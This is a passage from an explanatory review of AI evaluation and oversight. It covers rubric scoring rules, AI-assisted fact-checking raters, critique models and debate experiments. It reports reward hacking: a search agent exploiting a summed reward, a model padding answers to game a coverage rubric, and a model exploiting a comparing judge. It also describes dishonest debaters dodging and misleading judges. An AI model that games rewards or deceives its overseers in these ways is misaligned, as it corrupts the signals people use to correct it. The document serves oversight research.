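| Average with equal weights | **0.63** | 0.60 |
| Average with half the weight on completeness | 0.50 | **0.60** |
| Minimum | 0.10 | **0.60** |
| Product | 0.08 | **0.22** |
| Harmonic mean | 0.25 | **0.60** |
| Gate: completeness of at least 0.5, then average | 0 | **0.60** |
| Gate: accuracy of at least 0.7, then average | **0.63** | 0 |

The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, which for A is 3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1). With a gate, an answer scores zero unless it reaches a set level on one criterion.

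**A weighted sum or average** lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable if the reader would accept the same trade. But small changes in the weights can change the result. In the example, B overtakes A once completeness gets more than 37.5% of the weight, compared with 33.3% under equal weights. Chen and colleagues' three-part factuality reward was also a weighted sum, so a long answer about the wrong subject could outscore a short, relevant one.

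**The minimum** counts only the score on the weakest criterion. It works well for finding an answer's worst fault, but it gives a model in training no credit for improving on any other criterion. Roy Dipta and colleagues used the minimum to combine scores for the questions their model asked, because several useful questions could otherwise mask a harmful one.

**The product and the harmonic mean** fall sharply when any one score is low but still rise when the others improve. If A's completeness rises from 0.1 to 0.2, its harmonic mean rises by 0.17. If its accuracy rises from 0.9 to 1.0, its harmonic mean rises by only 0.002. An equal-weight average would rise by 0.033 in either case. A product also shrinks as criteria are added (ten scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.35), so it isn't a fair way to compare answers scored on different numbers of criteria. The geometric mean, which is the nth root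 of the product of n scores, avoids this problem.

**A gate** suits a fault that no other strength can make up for, such as advice to take a dangerous dose. The developer has to choose the right criterion and threshold, since the two gates in the table lead to different winners. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs that failed, Verma (2026) describes a search agent that learned to exploit a reward that summed five components. The fix was to make the reward depend on getting the answer right.

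The stricter rules are also more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a rubric has ten yes-or-no items and the judge wrongly fails 5% of the items that an answer meets. A perfect answer then scores 0.95 on average, but it passes all ten items only 60% of the time. With yes-or-no items, the minimum and the product both require a pass on every item, so both work poorly when the rubric is long and the judge is unreliable.

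Developers often use different rules to combine scores at different levels. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a model to split sentences into claims that a fact-checker can verify. They scored each claim with a weighted checklist and combined the scores with a geometric mean, so that one bad claim pulled down the score for the whole set. They then added the result to two other rewards with equal weight. Roy Dipta and colleagues likewise added seven rewards at the end. Both designs are strict within a component but let a model make up for a weak component with a strong one.

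### What happens when a model is trained on a rubric

Most rubric items check whether an answer contains something useful. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, cite an analysis of RubricHub, a widely used set of rubrics, in which 90.2% of items rewarded including something and only 8.6% rewarded leaving something out. A model can satisfy the first kind by writing more, and the coverage score doesn't penalise whatever else it adds.

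In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues published FORK, a reward meant to prevent this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions with rubrics. The table compares several versions of the reward. Precision here is the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct, and the win rate is against the original model.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Length compared with original |
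|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 50% by definition | 1.0 |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 times |
| Coverage with two general items added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 times |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 times |
| FORK (coverage and precision) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 times |

Training on coverage alone made the answers more complete according to the rubric, but the judge found them far worse. The answers were nearly four times as long, and only a quarter of their sentences were both needed and correct. The damage was much smaller on science questions, where the win rate was 38.6% with the coverage reward and 61.5% with FORK.

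FORK measures necessity by giving each rubric item one unit of credit and dividing it equally among the sentences that address it. If four sentences all warn about the kidneys, each gets a quarter of a unit. A single sentence that covers two items by itself gets two units. A model then sets a threshold, and any sentence below it counts as unnecessary. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage:

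reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

Ryu and colleagues tried adding rubric items that required everything in the answer to be necessary and correct, but the win rate rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%. This is probably because an answer could fail both items and still do well on the rest. When they instead had a model judge each sentence for necessity and correctness and combined the result with coverage through the harmonic mean, the win rate was 44.0%, even without the credit system. With the harmonic mean, a high coverage score could no longer compensate for failing on these two properties.

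Using the harmonic mean also mattered. With a simple average of precision and coverage, the model reached slightly higher precision (55.3%) but covered only 26.2% of the rubric, because writing fewer unnecessary sentences could make up for missing items. A version of FORK that gave coverage somewhat more weight matched the coverage reward, covering 35.8% of the rubric with nearly twice the precision.

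The simpler overall preference reward did almost as well as FORK. It gave the model credit when a judge, considering coverage, necessity and correctness, preferred its answer to the original model's. When Ryu and colleagues repeated the comparison with differently worded instructions to the judge, FORK had the higher win rate on their own medical questions (84.8% to 80.8%), and overall preference had the higher win rate on HealthBench, another medical benchmark (89.4% to 88.6%). The win rate is itself an overall judgement, which gives a model trained on overall judgements some advantage. FORK's clearer benefit was that its answers covered more of the rubric.

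Language models did all the scoring in these experiments. Ryu and colleagues trained with a grader whose judgements of which sentences were necessary correlated only moderately (0.53) with those of stronger models, and a patient might value an explanation that the grader and the stronger models all labelled unnecessary. The drop to 3.1% is so large that human readers would probably have disliked the longer answers too, but the small differences between FORK and overall preference may not appear with human raters.

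### Which approach suits which task

A single overall judgement makes most sense when people can tell how good an answer is by reading or using it. Someone who asked for a wedding toast or a clearer version of an email can judge the result directly, and a list of criteria might miss what makes it good. An overall judgement is also cheaper to collect, and it can reflect faults that nobody predicted. It makes less sense when quality depends on facts that raters would have to look up, because confident mistakes then count in the model's favour.

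A list of separate judgements is worth the extra work when an important property is easy to overlook, when experts know what a good answer needs but are too expensive to hire for judging every answer, or when the developer needs to know why a model scores badly. Each item should be one the available raters can judge reliably. Asking an untrained rater whether a medical answer is accurate produces a separate accuracy score, but it may mostly reflect the answer's tone.

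For training, the developer should choose a rule for combining scores based on what a reader would accept. A gate suits requirements with no exceptions, if judges can apply it reliably. A harmonic or geometric mean suits properties such as relevance and accuracy, when an answer needs at least some of each. A weighted sum is better kept for properties that can compensate for one another. A rubric that mostly rewards added content also needs a measure of what the answer should have left out.

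Many tasks call for both kinds of judgement, and their order matters. Hosking and colleagues also collected overall scores from the raters who had checked for errors. These scores followed almost every listed kind of error more closely than the scores of people who had not seen the list. Going through a list first therefore leads raters to give its items more weight in their overall verdict, which makes that verdict less useful as an independent check on the list. For the ibuprofen question, a developer could have pharmacists rule out dangerous answers, trained raters work through the rubric before giving an overall score, and a few people who have never seen the rubric compare whole answers with the original model's.

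## Helping human raters check more with AI assistance

Raters miss many factual errors because looking things up takes time and knowledge. An AI system can search the web or read a long document in seconds, so researchers have tried using AI to help raters.

### Two ways to bring in an AI

With rater assistance, an AI gives the rater information about the output, such as relevant quotations, a list of possible flaws or a verdict with reasons. The rater then makes the final decision.

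The other arrangement divides the cases. The AI judges every case and estimates how confident it is. Its verdict stands where its confidence is high, and people judge the rest. This can beat the AI working alone even if people are less accurate overall, because the change in accuracy is

gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the AI's accuracy on them)

People only need to be better on the cases they receive. A developer can also combine the two arrangements by giving raters help with those cases.

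The main danger of AI assistance is overreliance, where raters accept the AI's conclusion when their own judgement would have been better. Researchers measure it by comparing raters with and without assistance on the cases the AI gets wrong.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both arrangements on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and the researchers used their majority verdict as the gold label for scoring everyone else.

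The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split a sentence into claims, searched for evidence for and against them, selected exact quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining attempts that gave that verdict.

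| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single raters without help | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of raters without help | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with raters judging the low-confidence cases | 89.3% |
| AI, with raters who saw evidence judging the low-confidence cases | 91.3% |

An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI.

People took over when the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, which happened for 280 sentences. The AI was correct for 60.5% of these, and the raters' majority vote was correct for 71.3%. Since these sentences are 14.6% of the total, the 10.8-point gain on them raises overall accuracy by 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%.

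Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also did better than the AI alone.

### Why evidence worked better than a verdict

The researchers then compared ten groups of raters. Nine groups each received a different form of assistance, and the tenth worked without help. The table shows how accurate single raters were on the 280 sentences. The last figure is calculated from the others in its row.

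| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Quotations and search results helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. No other form of assistance, including showing raters two opposed arguments, significantly improved overall accuracy.

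This is probably because the AI was better at finding information than at drawing conclusions from it. These were the sentences it was least sure about, and its verdict was wrong for about four in ten of them. A search can still find the right page when the AI misreads it, and a rater who sees only the quotation has to interpret it without the AI's verdict. Selecting quotations seems to have helped too, since search results alone raised accuracy only to 68.7%.

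The researchers told raters in several places that the AI could be wrong. In another experiment, they offered a bonus equal to the hourly wage for at least 80% accuracy. Raters who saw the AI's verdicts still followed the wrong ones. Every kind of assistance also made raters slower on the cases they judged.

### Practice and the limits of the result

Once raters had gained experience, showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy. In a later round, raters without help judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. Seeing the AI's full output with its confidence reduced accuracy to 70.0%, so the AI's conclusions could still mislead experienced raters.

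Practice may also explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The first figure comes from the opening round, and the second from a later round open to people who had already taken part. Dividing the cases in the final round gave 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence. The comparison between separate groups (67.3% against 73.3%) is therefore better evidence that quotations help less experienced raters.

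The study by Jain and colleagues improved a narrow check but did not widen it. Raters judged single sentences rather than whole answers because reliable gold labels were easier to obtain for sentences. However, dividing the cases left people with only 15% of the sentences to judge, and a developer could use the time saved to have them check for completeness, though the study did not test this.

### The same methods on other tasks

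Dividing cases between people and AI has worked less well elsewhere. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested it on questions about science, long stories, factual research and deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, and the majority of human participants 49.9%. The best division reached 69.3%, a gain over the AI alone too small for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did not reliably identify those questions. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

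A larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), selected tasks on which both people and models make mistakes and collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The majority vote of three people was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7%, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have reached 78.0%. None of the methods tested came close to that on average. Across 260 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure, even the rule that did best on the test questions averaged 0.3 points below the better of people and AI alone.

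Shi and colleagues also showed raters three possible answers from Sonnet with a short reason for each. They put the answers in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence, hoping to make raters less likely to accept its first choice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%. Raters became 7.3 points more accurate on questions Sonnet got right, but their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions it got wrong. Raters without help recognised 89.7% of unsafe plans written for AI agents, compared with 81.2% for raters who saw Sonnet's answers. The researchers caution that these comparisons do not show that the assistance caused the differences.

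An assistant can also unintentionally narrow the question people answer. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each task into smaller questions and pass the ones it was unsure of to people. When the task was to decide whether an AI was behaving deceptively, the smaller questions covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice. People could answer all of them without considering deception, and this assistance did not improve accuracy on any of the three deception datasets.

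AI assistance can still help raters who sometimes rely on it too much. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI's recommendations while reviewing legal cases against a list of requirements. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more by following its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones. They did better than the AI alone on most requirements.

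### Critique models

A fact-checking assistant helps raters check only whether claims are true, while a critique model can also point out omissions and irrelevant passages because it describes an output's problems in ordinary language.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model at OpenAI to criticise summaries. Raters read a summary meant to cover one aspect of a text, then listed as many flaws as they could. Those who could consult eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Most of the model's critiques were about missing information.

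Raters might have listed more flaws only because they accepted bad critiques. To test this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. AI help raised the share of planted flaws that raters found from 27% to 45%, which is still less than half. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted raters' critiques valid, compared with 73% for raters working alone, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

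Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognise flawed answers without being able to explain the flaws. They found no clear evidence that this gap narrowed as models became more capable. A rater benefits only from the flaws the model describes, so a lack of critiques is weak evidence that an output is good.

Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, describe each bug, and rate critiques of the altered code. OpenAI then used the ratings to train CriticGPT, a critique model based on GPT-4. Because the programmers already knew about one serious bug, they could easily tell whether a critique had missed it.

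CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced programmers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On bugs that ChatGPT produced itself, raters preferred the model critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false alarms.

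Programmers who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than programmers working alone, with fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own reviews. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT, which suggests that they helped mainly by removing bad comments. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, another rater reviewed the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, that rater agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the score substantially. Without critiques, a second rater marked down a "flawless" answer this heavily only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general.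 About three quarters of the reported problems also did not lead to a much lower score.

McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training a model on verdicts from AI-assisted raters makes it better. They assumed it would if raters caught more bugs, but warned that AI critics could introduce consistent biases of their own. When a rater cannot tell whether a critique is right, an AI could criticise the critique, as Shah and colleagues suggest.

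Later researchers have trained critics to improve answers as well as judge them. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critique when it leads a model to write a better revision. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic first to detect errors and then to help correct them. In a sample of 600 critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, 96.2% had correctly judged the original answer. The sample excluded every critique that failed, so this figure does not estimate how often the critic raises false alarms.

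OpenAI also uses a model to review every proposed change to its internal code, and over 80% of developers' reactions are positive, according to Trębacz's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025). The reviewer works much better when it can read the whole codebase instead of only the change. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI chose to limit false alarms even though this meant missing more bugs, and developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Trębacz warns that developers may come to rely on the reviewer too much.

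### When research makes a wrong answer more convincing

One experiment casts doubt on whether giving raters time to investigate would solve overreliance. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language.

1. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right.
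2. They read GPT-4's answer and were free to revise their estimate. The researchers had told them that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always.
3. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. Overall, participants who received these questions were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it.

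On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. Many who found no contradicting information treated this as support for GPT-4. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

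Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. The experiment does not fully isolate this cause, because everyone saw GPT-4's answer before doing their research. People who did their research before seeing the answer might also have found the wrong answers convincing. The result may not hold for experts, easier questions or more elaborate forms of assistance.

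Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment in which people talking to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged fewer messages with the model were more often right. The researchers suggest that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted what the model told them. This can raise the combined score without anyone detecting an error in the model's reasoning, and the advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

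### What to show, when to show it and which cases to send

A designer deciding what to show raters can start with how often the AI is right about the cases they will judge. Suppose the accuracy rates in Google DeepMind's comparison stayed the same however often the AI was right. Raters who saw only evidence would then do better than raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts if the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI alone would do better than either group. Showing a single rater the verdict would therefore be the best choice only in the narrow range between those figures. The exact percentages depend on the raters and the task, but a verdict can be a poor form of help even when it is usually right.

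Evidence supplied by an assistant can mislead raters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A designer can reduce this risk by having raters mark the words in a quotation that settle the question, and by having the assistant search for contradicting evidence as well as support. For properties such as completeness, where there may be nothing to quote, a list of possible omissions is more useful.

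Shi and colleagues propose that raters record their own judgement before they see any advice. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that measures which force people to think for themselves reduce overreliance, though users like them less. In the confirmation bias experiment, participants gave a first estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer, and their confidence in its wrong answers still rose. But they were mostly guessing about unfamiliar subjects. A designer could instead have raters finish their own research and record a verdict before they see the AI's findings, then ask them to explain any change. This takes longer, so it makes most sense where a mistake would be serious.

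Before using an AI's confidence to decide which cases people check, a developer should collect gold labels for a sample and confirm that people are more accurate than the AI on the low-confidence cases. The developer should then test the confidence threshold on a separate sample and recheck it whenever the AI or the raters change.

Even a good threshold leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. In Google DeepMind's study, the AI was wrong about roughly 111 of the 280 sentences sent to human raters and roughly 125 of the 1,638 that were not. More than half of its mistakes were therefore in sentences that raters would not see, so even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Sending raters a random sample of the confident cases would show how common these mistakes are, though it would not correct all of them.

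An AI's confidence that an answer has one property is also a poor guide to whether humans should check that answer for another. An AI fact-checker could be certain that every sentence in an answer about ibuprofen is accurate, even though the answer omits the risk to the kidneys. A developer who also cares about completeness should have humans review some whole answers regardless of the fact-checker's confidence, choosing them at random or because a mistake would be dangerous.

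## Using debate to choose what the human checks

Reviewing answers at random works well for learning how often a model makes mistakes, but is unlikely to find a particular one. Suppose one of an argument's 1,000 claims is false. A rater who checks ten claims at random has a 1% chance of finding it, and would have to check 500 to have an even chance. But an opponent who knows which claim is false and wants to win the argument has a reason to point it out, and then the rater needs to check only that claim.

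In debate, two models argue before a judge, who decides between them. The judge still reads only a small part of what could be checked, but each model has an incentive to direct the judge to the other's worst mistake.

### The procedure, move by move

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train models on questions that people cannot judge unaided:

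1. Both models see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human reads the exchange and decides which model won.
5. One model's win is the other's loss, and training makes each model more likely to argue in ways that win.

One model can play both sides, which keeps them equally strong. If human time is short, a reward model can judge most of the debates. After training, users see only the answer from step 2, so the model doesn't need to debate each question.

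In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has heard nothing about prices, beaches or the weather in February. But if Alice had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she should have used it, so a short exchange between good debaters can replace a much longer comparison.

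Debate can narrow what the human checks only if a debater can win by refuting a single claim. A model that shows one of its opponent's claims to be false can ignore the rest, whereas speakers in debating competitions lose marks for leaving points unanswered. Arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence need an extra rule, because one doubtful piece does not defeat them. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other debater has overstated it.

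The proposal in "AI safety via debate" depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper presents this as something to test.

### What it means when the opponent finds nothing

How far a human can trust an unchallenged argument depends on how good the opponent is at finding false claims. Suppose half of all 1,000-claim arguments contain one false claim, and the opponent finds it 80% of the time and never wins with a bad objection. If the opponent finds nothing, the chance that the argument contains a false claim falls from 50% to 17%. With an opponent that finds only 20% of false claims, it falls to 44%. Checking ten random claims and finding no errors would lower it only to 49.7%, so even the weak opponent is more useful than ten random checks.

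Sampling is better than debate for measuring the error rate. If 100 of the 1,000 claims were false, ten random checks would find at least one about 65% of the time, and repeating the checks over many arguments would give a fair estimate of the rate. A debate might expose one false claim in this argument and one in an argument with no other errors, and the judge would see little difference between the two arguments. A developer who needs an error rate should keep sampling, even if debate is better at finding serious flaws.

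### Why a small check can settle a large question

Irving and colleagues explain the potential of debate by replacing the human with a computer program, H, that can do only quick calculations. By itself, H can answer questions that are easy to work out. If someone supplies an answer with evidence, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Adding an opponent extends this further. In a debate of two statements about a question q, Alice can win if

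there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1

where 1 means that the judge accepts her side. With more turns, perfect debaters can lead H to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take an impractically long time.

Counting prime numbers shows how debate can narrow what the judge has to check. There are 78,498 primes below one million, but suppose Alice says there are 78,500. She must then say how many fall in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, Alice divides it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up and whether that number is prime.

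In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge needs to read. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, and the other points to a step that does not follow. The judge reads the pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. If the calculation has s simple logical steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 13 bits for 1,000 steps and 23 for a million. They prove that reading on this scale is enough for every problem that an efficient debate can settle.

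Irving and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a protocol for debaters with realistic limits. The judge again rules only on a disputed step of a calculation too large for the judge to perform. Human judgement is also harder to measure than bits. A person may need a page of context to understand one step of a legal argument, and may still get it wrong. Irving and colleagues call their mathematical results analogies, and say that only experiments can establish whether debate works with people.

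### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program trained to recognise a digit from a few lit pixels. When it saw six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time.

In the debate version, both debaters saw the whole image. The honest one argued for the true digit and the liar for a false one. After announcing their digits, they took turns revealing lit pixels until the judge could see six, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted better. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images, even though the researchers counted an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine false digits would have won. With four pixels, the judge classified 48.2% of images correctly when the pixels were random, and the honest debater won 85.2% of the time.

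The liar had to choose a digit in advance. Without this rule, the liar could win if the judge chose any wrong digit, and the honest debater's success rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%. Written debates have the same weakness if a debater can change the meaning of a claim after someone attacks it.

Most of the successful lies passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9. Debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so the honest debater could not show that a stroke was missing by pointing to the blank area where an 8 would have one. A text debate in which debaters may only quote from the answer would have the same problem with omissions.

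The experiment shows that adversarial selection can work when the evidence is genuine and the judge is predictable. The evidence was pixels, so it had no wording that could mislead the judge. The debaters had full access to the judge and chose their moves by searching through possible games, but human judges are less predictable.

### The question put to the judge

Debate changes which part of an answer the judge checks, but the question the judge must answer still determines which flaws count. The table shows which objections to the ibuprofen answer, with its five quoted pages, could win the debate under three different questions.

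| Question for the judge | A quotation does not support its claim | A sixth page shows a claim is false | The kidney warning is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the quotations support the claims? | Yes | No | No |
| Are the claims true? | Only if the claim is also false | Yes | No |
| Which answer is better for this person? | Yes, if it matters to them | Yes | Yes |

Menick and colleagues suggested debate as a remedy for cherry-picked citations, and Nakano and colleagues similarly proposed training models to find evidence for and against a claim. In the ibuprofen case, the opponent would have a reason to find the sixth page. But finding that page would not help the opponent win if the judge may decide only whether the five original quotations support the answer.

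The opponent can also quote selectively, so judges should see where each side's quotations come from, and the software that blocks invented quotations should check both sides. The first model also needs a chance to reply, such as by pointing out that the sixth page describes a different drug.

Irving and colleagues suggested an instruction that goes beyond accuracy: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people that OpenAI ran in 2019. The team's experience supports judging usefulness as well as truth. Dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. The team came to ask judges whether a claim together with an objection was "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. Debaters could also object to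 the overall structure of an argument without having to find a false sentence in it.

Asking a judge a broad question can make it easier to exploit. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems at Google DeepMind. In a side experiment without a critic, a model judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one. The model in training learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that assessed one solution, because the comparing judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

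Narrow questions can also be badly chosen. In the main experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Even if a critic exposed a false step, the answer could still be right, so the judge might have to solve the whole problem. Judging whether that step followed from the previous one would have been easier, and much closer to the small check that, in theory, is all the judge needs to make.

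A designer can let the debate range widely while keeping the judge's final check narrow. The opponent may raise any flaw that would matter to the reader, including an omission, and the judge decides whether that flaw is real and how much it matters. For the ibuprofen answer, the judge would need to establish only that the warning is missing and that this person needs it.

### Experiments with human judges

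Barnes and colleagues tested debate on tricky physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One person argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater avoided questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or later claimed to have meant something else.

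The team responded by making each round focus on one disputed claim from the round before. They also introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions copies of the opponent that cannot communicate with one another. If the copies explain a claim differently, the debater can show the judge the contradiction. This is easy to do with models because developers can copy them, but human debaters could only approximate it. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped. They aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

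Earlier experiments with only one or two rounds of argument had found no significant benefit from debate, but Michael and colleagues (2023) obtained a clearer result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges answered hard questions about stories they had not read, while human debaters could read the stories and quote from them. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the right answer only half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) used models as debaters on similar questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

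In both studies, the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, so debate may have helped mainly by showing the judge the right passage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), an earlier Google DeepMind study led by Kenton, tested model judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate generally did better than a single adviser, but when the judge already had all the information, it did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. A rater with no time to read five medical pages is closer to a judge who can't see the text, so the hidden-text results are relevant to partial checks.

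*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026), reported a study that did not hide a text from the judge. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. The study analysed 507 human decisions across all its conditions.

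People who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while those who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate did help people revise false beliefs, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so they would probably have improved somewhat just by guessing again. Their final accuracy was also only 7.6 points above chance.

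Combining judges raised accuracy further. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy. Across the debate and discussion groups, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A developer could therefore discard low-confidence verdicts, although many debates would then produce no usable verdict.

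### When model judges benefit

Model judges did not improve as consistently as people did. When Carro and colleagues gave them no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most other models showed no significant change. Many of the models already knew the facts, so debate had less room to help them than it had with people.

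In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a way to predict which judges would benefit from debate. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In one condition, the solver argued for its solution. In the other, a critic could agree or disagree with it. Neither side had to defend a position it would not have chosen, so the condition with a single adviser was a fairer comparison than in many earlier studies.

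The gains in the table are differences in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, and shows how often the judge had checked the solution itself instead of relying on the debaters.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself: adviser → debate |
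|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

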